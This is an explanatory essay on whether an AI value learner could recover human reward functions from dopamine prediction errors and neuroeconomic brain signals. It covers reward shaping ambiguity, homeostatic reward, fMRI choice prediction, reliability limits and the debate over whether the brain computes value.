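The standard equation uses a single prediction, the average future reward. In 2020, Dabney and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons use different predictions, some higher than others, which together represent the whole range of possible rewards.

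Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice, with equal probability. A neuron that learns equally from good and bad surprises will come to expect 5 drops. An optimistic neuron, which learns four times as much from good surprises, will settle at 8, where the upward and downward adjustments balance ($4 \times (10 - 8) = 8 - 0$). A pessimistic neuron, with the opposite bias, will settle at 2. If 5 drops now arrive, the pessimistic neuron fires in a burst, the optimistic one falls below its resting rate, and the neutral one doesn't react.

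*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises evidence from recordings that dopamine neurons differ in the size of reward at which their response switches from negative to positive, and in how strongly they weight good surprises compared with bad ones. These two differences are correlated, as the theory predicts, and researchers can use them to reconstruct the distribution of rewards the animal experienced. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity among single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex.

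For a value learner this adds useful detail, since it could show how someone regards a gamble as well as its average payoff. But it also complicates the task of working backwards. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, each neuron $i$ has its own value estimate $V_i$, and its error is

$$\delta_i = r + \gamma V_i(s') - V_i(s).$$

Recording another neuron therefore adds unknown values as well as an equation. It is also unclear whether the brain keeps the estimates separate when it calculates errors. According to *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, it might compute a separate error from each kind of estimate, or combine optimistic and pessimistic estimates first and compute a single error. Recovering reward requires knowing which values to put into the formula.

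### The causal-learning account

Distributional coding modifies the prediction-error theory, but Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reject its standard version in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that after an important event, such as a drop of sugar water, animals learn by searching their memory for cues that came before it more often than chance would explain. In their theory, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes. A cue can also become important in this way once the animal has learned that it leads to sugar.

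The two theories make similar predictions in most classical experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in mice on which they differ. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where the evidence that dopamine signals prediction errors had been strongest.

In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, every 12 seconds on average. The drops should have been most surprising at the beginning, so prediction errors should have started high and declined slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they were probably not just slowly discovering that they liked sugar. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, although a drop that comes early should produce a larger prediction error.

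In another test, the researchers permanently lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. A later reward is worth less, so the dopamine response to the tone should have shrunk. The mice adjusted their licking to the new delay, but their dopamine response to the tone showed no significant change. When the sugar stopped coming, the mice stopped licking in response to the tone long before the tone stopped triggering dopamine release.

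Perhaps the most direct test gave mice two cues in a row, followed by sugar. On the standard theory, value spreads backwards from the sugar to the second cue, and from there to the first. Jeong and colleagues kept the dopamine neurons suppressed from the second cue until the sugar came, which should have prevented the mice from learning about the first cue, but all the mice learned. Jeong and colleagues also found that the dopamine response did not move gradually backwards in time from reward to cue during learning, though Amo and colleagues (2022) had reported that it did.

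These results are awkward for the standard theory, but a defender could try to explain them by changing an assumption. Every prediction-error model has to assume some way in which the animal divides its experience into situations, or "states". Jeong and colleagues used conventional assumptions and admit that they can't exclude all others, since the possibilities are unlimited. They consider this a weakness of the theory because it makes the theory impossible to refute. They do not reject prediction errors in general, and their own theory includes errors about how often events occur.

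The same laboratory has since found a regularity that the standard theory doesn't predict. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of mice to associate a tone with sugar, for about an hour a day. One group had 60 seconds between trials and needed 94 trials on average to learn. The other had 600 seconds and needed only 8.8. Both groups learned after about the same total time, so the extra trials seem to have made no difference. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 trials respectively. The causal account can explain this because, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes it, memories of possible causes last longer when rewards are further apart. The standard model treats the speed of learning as a free parameter, so one could adjust it to fit these results, but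 the model would not explain why the adjustment is needed.

Qian and colleagues found evidence against the causal account. They taught animals that a cue predicts reward, then added extra rewards. The extra rewards weakened the response to the original cue more when they came without a cue than when a different cue preceded them. If animals learn by looking back from each reward, the response should weaken about as much in both cases, because the original cue precedes the same reduced share of rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* calls this conclusion premature because animals may treat the two cues as versions of the same thing, in which case a familiar cue still precedes every extra reward that has a cue.

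The dispute is not settled, and some positions fall between the two. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats that were learning about cues. The cues didn't acquire value, but the rats did learn what followed them. So dopamine may help animals learn what leads to what, not only how good things are. Others think it directs attention, or that it produces wanting. Meanwhile, *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* describes the prediction-error theory as resting on a large body of evidence, including experiments that switch dopamine neurons on and off.

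A value learner can use the formula to recover reward from dopamine only if dopamine carries the error that the formula describes. On the causal account, punishments also count as important events, and animals learn their causes in the same way they learn the causes of rewards. If that account is right, a strong dopamine response could show that an event matters to someone without showing that she wants it.

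### Working backwards from the error

Suppose nevertheless that the standard theory is right and that researchers can measure the error perfectly. Mineault and colleagues suggest in their roadmap that it may be possible to use these errors to recover the reward function. The definition of the prediction error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, rearranges to

$$r = \delta - \gamma V(s') + V(s).$$

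Say the discount factor is 0.9, the old situation has a value of 5, the new one has a value of 6, and the error is 1.4. The reward is then $1.4 - 5.4 + 5 = 1.0$.

However, the recording gives only the error, 1.4. If the values were 3 and 5 instead, the same error would imply a reward of $1.4 - 4.5 + 3 = -0.1$, and the event would be mildly unpleasant.

This is not a peculiarity of the numbers. Choose any function $\varphi$ that assigns a number to each situation, and subtract it from the values, so that $V'(s) = V(s) - \varphi(s)$. Then change the rewards to compensate:

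$$r' = r + \gamma \varphi(s') - \varphi(s).$$

The new prediction error is

$$\delta' = r + \gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s) + \gamma\bigl(V(s') - \varphi(s')\bigr) - \bigl(V(s) - \varphi(s)\bigr) = \delta.$$

The terms in $\varphi$ cancel. In the example, $\varphi$ was 2 for the old situation and 1 for the new one. Watching the person learn doesn't help, because equal errors change both sets of values by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays the same. Two people with different reward functions could produce identical dopamine signals all their lives if they started with suitably different expectations.

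Computer scientists call this change to the rewards *potential-based shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it as a way of giving a machine extra rewards that speed up its learning without altering what it should do. Over a whole course of action, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl(\gamma\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)\bigr) = -\varphi(s_0),$$

because each term cancels part of the next, and discounting shrinks what is left at the far end to nothing. Every plan that starts from the same situation therefore loses the same amount, and the best plan remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of extra reward guarantees this in every environment.

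So the ambiguity is harmless if an AI only has to find the best plan for someone. It can use either reward function, provided that it distinguishes the same situations and discounts the future at the same rate as she does. The ambiguity matters if the AI needs to know what she values for its own sake. Take Schultz's monkey again, with no discounting. On the natural description, water has a reward of 1 and the tone has a reward of 0. Now let $\varphi$ be 1 for the situation just after the tone and 0 otherwise. The tone then has a reward of 1, the water that follows it has a reward of 0, and the absence of that water is a punishment in itself. On this description, the monkey values the tone for its own sake but at first expects something bad to follow it. When water first arrives, the monkey is pleasantly surprised that nothing bad has happened. Once it no longer expects something bad, only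 the tone produces a burst. The errors are exactly the ones that Schultz recorded.

The same problem also affects comparisons between people. An AI with one glass of water for two people might try to give it to whoever finds it more rewarding, but the recordings are compatible with any reward value for each person, including 1.0 and −0.1.

The AI also can't safely change the discount rate. A smoker who discounts heavily will neglect her health, and an AI looking after her might have good reason to take a longer view. But if it replaced her discount factor $\gamma$ with its own $\gamma'$, the extra rewards would no longer cancel. Each step would leave a remainder of $(\gamma - \gamma')\varphi(s')$, so the AI's plans would depend on which of the equivalent reward functions it had picked.

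Researchers could try to measure the values separately, using activity elsewhere in the brain. A measurement error that is the same in every situation matters little, because it shifts all rewards equally, but one that varies between situations will distort the rewards. Researchers would also need to know the discount factor, since using 0.8 instead of 0.9 changes the reward in the first example to 1.6. There may not be a single discount factor. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes a model built from many small agents, each with its own discount factor. The model's error signal also matched recordings of dopamine.

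A better solution may be to vary the circumstances. Under the strange description, water has a reward of 1 when the monkey gets it without a tone, but 0 when it follows a tone. We can reject that description if we assume that water is equally rewarding whatever came before it. With enough experiments of this kind, the assumption removes much of the ambiguity, but it is false for an animal whose thirst varies.

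### Rewards that depend on need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by what an outcome does for the body. The body has a setpoint for each of several variables, such as temperature, water and glucose. Write $h_i$ for the current level of a variable and $h_i^*$ for its setpoint. An animal's *drive* measures how far its internal state $H$ is from the setpoints:

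$$D(H) = \Bigl(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Bigr)^{1/m}.$$

The parameters $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive rises with large deviations. If an outcome changes the internal state by $K$, its reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r = D(H) - D(H + K).$$

Suppose that $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, and an animal is 4 units short of water but needs nothing else. Its drive is $\sqrt{4^4} = 16$. One unit of water reduces the deficit to 3 and the drive to 9, so the reward is 7. The next three units bring rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth unit takes the animal past its setpoint, so its reward is −1.

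The formula also fits other facts about behaviour. One need tends to suppress interest in satisfying another (hungry animals, for example, are less interested in sex). Under the formula, if the animal is 3 units short of food as well, the first unit of water has a reward of only about 5.6. The formula predicts caution too, because two units of water for certain have a reward of 12, whereas an even chance of four units or none has an expected reward of 8.

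But the brain can't wait for digestion before it calculates a reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it estimates the effect of food and drink from taste and other sensations in the mouth. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water into their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly into their stomachs. On this view, animals like saccharin because its sweetness makes the brain overestimate how much it will nourish them. An AI that promoted reward would then have to choose between meeting the body's needs and raising the brain's estimate of how well they are being met, which would differ for someone who lives on diet drinks.

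Homeostatic reward also provides a realistic case of the shaping problem. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that discounts the future and collects as much reward as possible will also keep its total discounted deviation from the setpoints as low as possible. One can derive this from shaping. If $\varphi$ is the drive itself, the reward of moving from state $H$ to state $H'$ becomes

$$r' = D(H) - D(H') + \gamma D(H') - D(H) = -(1-\gamma)D(H').$$

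Under the original description, the animal values relief, and the first unit of water has a reward of 7. Under the new one, thirst is bad for as long as it lasts, drinking is only a means of ending it, and the same unit has a reward of −0.9 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Both descriptions give the same prediction errors and the same best behaviour. But suppose an AI looks after a person and weights all times equally. If it promotes relief, it will be indifferent between keeping her comfortable all day and letting her get desperately thirsty before giving her a drink, as long as she starts and ends the day in the same state. If it tries to prevent thirst, it will keep a glass of water beside her.

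To apply the formula, researchers would also have to find the drive in the brain. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses the same theory to explain how dopamine responds to salt, but leaves open how to observe the drive function. Neural activity that changes with an animal's needs might represent either the internal state or the motivation that results from it.

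### Whether people have a fixed reward function

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what counts as reward, such as juice or money. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where Does Value Come From?*, point out that nobody does this in natural environments, so reinforcement learning theory doesn't explain where an animal's reward function comes from. The theory also has difficulty explaining why people value the same thing differently in different contexts. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people track their current and desired states on several dimensions at once, and value whatever brings the two closer.

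This extends the idea of a setpoint from the body to goals. Some setpoints, such as body temperature, hardly move, but others might change when someone takes up running or decides to quit smoking. Before a smoker decides to quit, a cigarette might bring her closer to where she wants to be, and afterward it might take her further away. A reward function that researchers estimated from her brain before she decided would then be out of date.

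It is formally correct to say that she has had the same reward function throughout and that her goals are among its inputs, just as thirst is an input to the reward of water. But this makes the claim that people have a fixed reward function almost empty, because any change in what someone wants could count as a new input. The claim has content only if the inputs are limited and people acquire goals according to stable rules. A value learner would have to discover those rules, and recordings of dopamine responses to juice reveal little about them.

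### The roadmap's own assessment

Mineault and colleagues, who made the suggestion about prediction errors, acknowledge many of these difficulties. In their view, the brain's reward function has several components, depends on the state of the body, and changes over a lifetime, so even one person may not have a single fixed function. A full solution would also have to account for differences between dopamine signals. They find surprisingly little research on how the brain encodes intrinsic rewards, with birdsong as the main exception. Most human experiments use simple gambling tasks designed to isolate one mechanism, and are poorly suited to learning what people find rewarding in life.

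The roadmap also describes a method that doesn't depend on dopamine. Researchers can train artificial neural networks on different objectives, such as recognising objects or predicting the next word, and see which network's internal activity best predicts activity in a part of the brain. The best network's objective is then a guess at what that part of the brain has learned to do. Brain-Score, a benchmark for such comparisons, should guide researchers towards better guesses. But the roadmap reports that scores on nine visual datasets had stayed roughly flat for six years, while progress on many other machine-learning benchmarks was rapid.

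Perhaps the networks are too similar, or the scores don't distinguish well between them, or the scores are too noisy. The German-to-English translation networks give some direct support to the second explanation, because they matched English speakers' brain activity as well as next-word predictors did. Translation and next-word prediction may both teach a network features of language that are useful for many purposes. Mineault and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet reverse-engineer the brain's objectives in this way. They recommend tests that distinguish the candidates more clearly, a wider variety of networks, and experiments that intervene in the brain. Even if this approach succeeded for vision, it would show what the visual system has learned to compute, which differs from what a person wants to see.

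For reward, they recommend studying natural decisions in which intrinsic rewards matter, and combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings. The combination could reduce the need to assume that people are rational. But shaping leaves both behaviour and prediction errors unchanged, so the combination would not by itself remove the ambiguity that shaping creates. This is true even for people who choose with noisy rationality, because shaping subtracts the same $\varphi(s)$ from the value of every option open to them in a given situation. Researchers would still need a separate measure of value, or a well-founded assumption about which events can be rewarding in themselves.

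## Subjective value and the prediction of choices from brain activity

Inferring rewards from prediction errors requires a separate measure of value, and neuroeconomists, who study how brains make economic choices, claim to have found one. Their central quantity is subjective value, which is how much a person would give for an option. A subjective value signal is brain activity that rises and falls with that amount. It reflects the value of the option as a whole. What the smoker would pay for a packet depends on all the pleasure, relief and coughing she expects from it, so the signal alone could not reveal which of these matters to her for its own sake.

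Researchers often measure subjective value with an auction against a random price. Suppose someone bids \$2 for a snack, and the experimenter draws a price. If the price is \$2 or less, she buys the snack at that price, and otherwise she gets nothing. Her best bid is what the snack is worth to her, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, pooled imaging studies that used this auction. They warn that tasks and goods differ so much across other studies that the differences may distort the map of value regions.

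### A common scale for unlike goods

According to WashU Medicine, Daniel Bernoulli, Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham suggested in the 18th century that people choose by working out the subjective value of each offer. To compare a cigarette with a bus ticket this way, the brain would need to value both on the same scale.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, looked for such a scale in monkeys that chose between different juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple, but four drops of apple to one of grape, and is undecided at three. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple to this monkey. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired according to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others according to the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. The second kind of neuron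 would respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple.

The same researchers reported in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* that a neuron's response to a juice did not depend on what the alternative was. An animal that values each juice the same whatever the alternative will choose consistently. If it prefers grape to apple and apple to water, it will also prefer grape to water. But Padoa-Schioppa later found that these neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, so the same firing rate can stand for a small amount of juice in one session and a large amount in another. A value learner could therefore compare readings for different goods within one setting, but could not simply compare a reading taken while someone chooses between snacks with one taken while they choose between cars.

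Most of the evidence in people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the blood-oxygen scans described earlier. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* summarises a study by Chib and colleagues in which activity in the same region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked what people would pay for money, trinkets and snacks. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports that activity in the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum), the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex followed people's preference rankings across four categories of goods.

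In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined the results of 206 imaging studies. They found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the ventral striatum reliably rises with subjective value. In the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, some studies find that activity rises with value and others find that it falls. A region that responds strongly to both very good and very bad things would produce this mixture, so an AI that relied only on insula activity might conclude that a person wants something that disgusts them. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* later used both of the 2013 findings to choose which brain regions to examine.

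### Predicting choices from passive viewing

These studies start with people's choices and look for matching brain activity. A value learner has to do the reverse and predict choices from brain activity. Brian Knutson's group did this in *Neural predictors of purchases* (2007). Activity in the nucleus accumbens rose for products people liked, while excessive prices raised activity in the insula and lowered it in the medial prefrontal cortex. Activity in each region helped predict whether people would buy a product moments later, even after the researchers accounted for what people said about the product.

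But these people were already deciding whether to buy. Other researchers have asked whether brain activity reveals preferences when nobody is making a choice, which would let an AI learn about options that a person has never been offered. Tusche, Bode and Haynes (2010) showed pictures of cars to men who were interested in cars but did not know they would later be asked about buying them. Seventeen men rated how attractive the cars were, and another fifteen did a different task while the cars appeared in the background. Afterwards all of them said which cars they would be willing to buy, though nobody had to buy one. A program that had learned to recognise patterns of brain activity distinguished the cars they would buy from those they would not. Dias (2010), in *Attended and unattended products direct buying options using the same neural circuits*, gives its accuracy in the medial prefrontal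 cortex as 73% for the attentive group and 76% for the distracted group, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy in the insula was similar. Activity in the striatum, which had been important in Knutson's experiment, did not predict the answers, perhaps because the cars had no price tags.

In *Choice from Non-Choice* (2011), Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at 20 consumer goods without choosing anything. Later, outside the scanner, the same people chose between the goods in all 190 possible pairs, twice each. The researchers ranked the goods by activity in the striatum or medial prefrontal cortex and predicted that people would choose the higher-ranked good in each pair. This was correct for 56% of choices, against 50% by chance. It was correct 83% of the time when the top-ranked good was paired with the bottom-ranked one, but that is only one of the 190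 pairs.

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2014) went further. They used a statistical procedure to select the parts of the brain useful for prediction, and tested the predictions on new items and new groups of people. Within individuals, the predictions were 61% accurate, where chance was again 50%.

Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, reanalysed the 2011 data and called the amount of measurement error "startling". Error in the brain measurements makes their influence on choice look weaker than it is. If $A$ is the true activity and $\mu$ is independent error, a simple linear model underestimates the effect by the factor

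$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{\mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(\mu)}.$$

If the variance of the measurement error is three times that of the brain activity, the estimated effect is a quarter of the real one. Better scanners could therefore improve the predictions considerably.

For now, though, evidence that is cheaper to collect than brain data predicts choices just as well. Webb and colleagues found that brain measurements were barely as good at predicting choices as the goods' prices and quality ratings, even when the researchers took into account the sizes of the differences between measurements. Combining the two predicted choices better than either alone, so the brain data did add some information. A person's earlier choices are better predictors still. When people faced the same pair a second time, they changed their minds only 9.3% of the time, so an AI that remembered the first choice would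 have predicted the second with about 91% accuracy. The case for brain data therefore depends on situations where there are no earlier choices or where earlier choices are a bad guide.

### Using brain signals to make people honest

Public goods, such as a park that everybody in a neighbourhood can use, are one case where ordinary evidence of what people value fails. If people who value the park more have to pay more for it, everyone has a reason to understate its value to them, and the neighbourhood may not build a park that would have been worth the money. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

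Economists have proved that no rule based only on what people report can completely solve the free-rider problem. Such a rule would have to provide a public good exactly when its benefits exceed its cost, make honest reporting each person's best choice whatever the others do, collect the full cost from the group, and ensure that nobody expects to lose by taking part. *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value* (Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues, 2009) avoided this limit by adding information that people do not report.

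In each of 50 trials, a person in the scanner learned how much an abstract public good was worth to her, either a low amount (\$0 to \$2) or a high amount (\$8 to \$10). A program predicted from her brain activity which she had seen. She then learned the size of her group, from 5 to 25 people, and the cost of the good, which was \$5 per member. Finally, she reported a low or a high value. The group got the good if the reported values added up to more than the cost, and anyone whose report didn't match the program's prediction paid a higher tax.

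The program doesn't have to guess very well for this to work. In a simplified version, suppose that lying saves a person \$1 in tax, that a disagreement with the program costs her \$6, and that the program is right 60% of the time. Her expected penalty is $0.4 \times 6 = 2.40$ dollars if she is honest and $0.6 \times 6 = 3.60$ dollars if she lies. The lie saves \$1 but costs an extra \$1.20, so she does better to tell the truth. More generally, if the program is right with probability $q$ and the penalty is $F$, telling the truth is better for her when $(2q-1)F$ is greater than the saving from a lie.

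In a preliminary experiment with 14 people, the program's accuracy was 60%, compared with 50% for chance. In the main experiment, with 10 people, it was 56%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it may have been no better than chance. Yet people with low values lied in only 3.5% of trials and people with high values in 0.5%. The groups obtained 93% of the greatest possible benefit, whereas the best rule without brain data would in theory have obtained 23%.

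Participants got no feedback until the experiment was over, so they could act only on what they believed about the scanner. They read in the instructions that its earlier accuracy was 60%, and they estimated 64% for themselves. A scanner that did nothing might have worked equally well for as long as people trusted it. But Krajbich and colleagues could not then have kept the promise that everyone can expect to gain, for which they required an accuracy of around 60%.

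Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagines a future in which a government scans a random sample of citizens instead of holding a vote on a highway, according to Caltech. That would be much harder than the experiment, in which the researchers assigned the values themselves. They knew the right answers when they trained the program, and it only had to distinguish someone who had just seen "\$9" from someone who had just seen "\$1". No one knows what a highway is worth to each citizen, which is why the problem arises. The researchers would have to train the program on something else, such as snacks, and assume that the common scale makes the result apply to highways too.

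### Forecasting what other people will choose

In some studies, the brain activity of a group of people has predicted other people's behaviour better than the group's own choices did. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) gave 30 people \$5 each and showed them 36 documentary film projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. Participants decided in the scanner whether to fund each project, knowing that one of their decisions would count. Eighteen of the projects later reached their funding target on Kickstarter.

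Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted what the people in the scanner would choose. Activity in the accumbens also forecast which projects would succeed on the internet, but medial prefrontal activity and the group's own choices did not. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study, with 32 people and another 36 projects, of which 14 succeeded.

Genevsky and colleagues explain this by dividing a choice into stages. The first is an emotional reaction to the project that many people share. The medial prefrontal cortex then combines this reaction with considerations that differ between people, such as risk. These considerations make a person's choices more consistent but less like everyone else's. Choices may also have forecast badly because the people in the scanner, whose average age was 23, were unlike the people who fund films on Kickstarter.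 Genevsky, Tong and Knutson tested this in a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*. ScienceBlog's *Brain Scans Outperform Behavior in Predicting What Markets Really Want* reports that the emotional signal generalised to groups with different demographics, while choices were less reliable when the groups differed. According to PsyPost's *Neuroforecasting new research shows brain activity can predict crowd preferences*, the emotional signal again came mainly from the accumbens.

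These results count against the assumption that choices always contain more information than the brain activity that precedes them. However, the same laboratory produced most of this evidence, and the number of projects limits the precision of the forecasts more than the number of people does. In the second study of 2017, predicting "no" every time would have been correct for 22 of the 36 projects, or 61%.

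A signal that leaves out what is peculiar to each individual is ideal for a marketing department, but an AI that is supposed to learn what one particular person values needs the part left out. From this signal, it might learn only that most people are attracted to a well-designed cigarette packet.

### Noise, disagreement and attention

An AI would also need brain measurements that stay roughly the same when repeated. *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020) combined 90 experiments in which a total of 1,008 people repeated a task in the scanner. The average reliability was 0.397, on a scale where 1 means that people keep their exact positions relative to one another and 0 means that the first scan gives no information about the second. The paper also analysed 11 common tasks in two further datasets, where reliability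 in the regions of interest ranged from 0.067 to 0.485.

These figures concern differences between people, such as whether one person's striatum responds more strongly to money than another's. A task that measures such differences poorly can still reveal which of two snacks a person prefers. Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) also replied that patterns across many parts of the brain can be much more reliable than the average activity of one region. Still, Webb and colleagues found severe error in the kind of data a value learner would use. Anyone who hopes to compare how much two people want the same thing has to take the low figures seriously.

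Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same scans. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses, several of them about value signals, and no two teams analysed the data in exactly the same way. One hypothesis was that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the amount a person could win. About 37% of teams found this in one group of participants and 21% in the other, who had seen a different range of gambles. In the first group, 84% of teams found that activity in this region fell as potential losses grew.

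The teams' underlying brain maps were more similar than their conclusions, and combining the maps produced substantial agreement. So the value signal is probably not an artefact of how researchers analyse scans. But an AI company that analysed one customer's scans in only one way could, like any single team, reach a conclusion that other analyses of the same scans would not support.

Even a perfectly reliable signal might mean something else. To infer what someone is thinking from which part of her brain is active is called reverse inference, and it goes wrong when the same part does other things. Suppose that a region is active 80% of the time when people are valuing something and 40% of the time when they are not, and that they are valuing something a fifth of the time. When the region is active, the probability that they are valuing something is only

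$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, analysed 466 experiments and found considerable overlap between value regions and the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people have no particular task. The overlap includes the central part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, so a rise in activity there might mean that the smoker values the packet in front of her, or that her mind has wandered. Experimenters reduce this problem by controlling what people do in the scanner, but an AI that followed someone through her day would have less control.

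The signal can also be confused with salience, which is how strongly something attracts attention, whether it is good or bad. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* separated value from salience in 18 people who were expecting rewards or punishments. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed value and showed no significant effect of salience, but activity in the ventral striatum followed both. The nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral striatum, so some of its success at forecasting markets may be due to its response to whatever attracts attention. That response would be a good basis for predicting sales, even though it is a poor basis for deciding what is worth having.

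Attention also affects choice itself. Krajbich reports in his doctoral thesis that people are more likely to choose an item if they look at it for longer, and that this isn't only because they look longer at what they like. In *The decision value computations in the vmPFC and striatum*, Lim, O'Doherty and Rangel (2011) found that activity in the value regions reflects the value of the item a person is looking at relative to the alternative. When her gaze moves from the chewing gum to the cigarettes, the signal can change even if her opinion of both stays the same. The person who arranges the display can therefore influence the measurement to some extent.

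### Whether the brain computes economic value

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain does not, by default, represent value on a single numerical scale and use it to choose. Their doubt is more basic than the earlier disagreements about how well researchers can read subjective value, because it concerns whether such a value exists in the brain.

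Their argument begins with the economists' concept of utility, which in Friedman's "as if" sense only summarises a person's choices, however she made them. Psychologists have described many ways of choosing that don't involve an overall value for each option. Someone choosing between flats might pick the one with the shorter commute and look at the rent only if the commutes are about the same. A researcher could fit values to that person's choices afterwards, even though the person never calculated any.

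Hayden and Niv also propose that people and animals could learn to choose through *direct policy learning*, in which good results make an action more likely in similar situations and bad results make it less likely. The animal learns tendencies to act, without estimating how good each option is. A monkey that has learned to take the grape juice unless there is more than three times as much apple will choose exactly like a monkey that multiplies the amount of each juice by its value per unit and compares the results. Neurons that carry the strength of its tendency will also fire more for larger offers, as will neurons that reflect attention or arousal, or that represent which juice is coming. Nearly everyone therefore expects to find a correlation between firing and value.

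The best reply is that interfering with the neurons changes choices in ways the value theory predicts. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switched off an area of the orbitofrontal cortex while mice chose between juices. The relative value of the juices, as measured by the mice's choices, then changed erratically, and the choices became more variable. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, report that weak electrical stimulation disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices without altering the value of either.

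Defenders can add that a common scale requires people to store less information. Someone can choose between any two of Levy's 20 goods by storing 20 values, whereas storing a separate preference for each pair would take 190. A common scale also explains why people can choose sensibly between things they have never compared, and why choices in that experiment were so consistent. When participants preferred one good to a second and the second to a third, they preferred the first to the third in 96% of cases.

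This evidence shows that the orbitofrontal cortex matters for economic choice, but it doesn't quite show that the region computes a number for value. Niv and others have proposed that it keeps track of which situation the animal is in, and disturbing that would disrupt choices too. Perhaps the brain uses a common scale for some choices, such as between quantities of juice, and simpler rules for others. In that case, a value learner could find a number in the brain for what a person would give for a drink, but might find none for her career or her friendships. A program could still learn to predict those choices from her brain activity, but it would be predicting the outcome of a process that doesn't use such a number, and the "value" would exist only in the program.

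### Mindless economics

Some economists think that none of this bears on preferences, even if the brain does compute values. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that when an economist says a person gets more utility from tea than from coffee, he means that she would choose tea. In their view, the theory is about her choices and not her brain, so no discovery about her brain can refute it, and evidence about her preferences has to come from her choices.

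They apply the same reasoning to what is good for people. Economists count a change as an improvement for someone if she would choose it, but they don't offer this as a theory of happiness or as therapy. A neuroscientist who shows that a smoker gets no pleasure from cigarettes has not proved the economist wrong, because the economist never claimed that the smoker enjoyed them.

Economists can still address her problem. Gul and Pesendorfer themselves had published a theory of temptation in 2001, based on choices between sets of options. If the smoker would rather go to a café that sells only coffee than to one that sells coffee and cigarettes, even though she could order just coffee in either, her choice of café reveals that the cigarettes tempt her. An observer who saw only what she bought would miss this. Choices contain more information than purchases alone, and an AI could collect a good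 deal of it without brain scans.

Colin Camerer replied in *The Case for Mindful Economics* (2008) by comparing the brain to the firm. Economists once treated the firm as a box that turned labour and materials into products, and they later learned a great deal by studying the contracts and incentives inside it. He argues that brain data could similarly measure things that economic theories mention but treat as hidden, and help predict choices in new circumstances. If brain data improve such predictions, they are useful by the standard that Gul and Pesendorfer accept. The evidence supports Camerer on this point, though the improvement has been modest except perhaps in forecasting markets.

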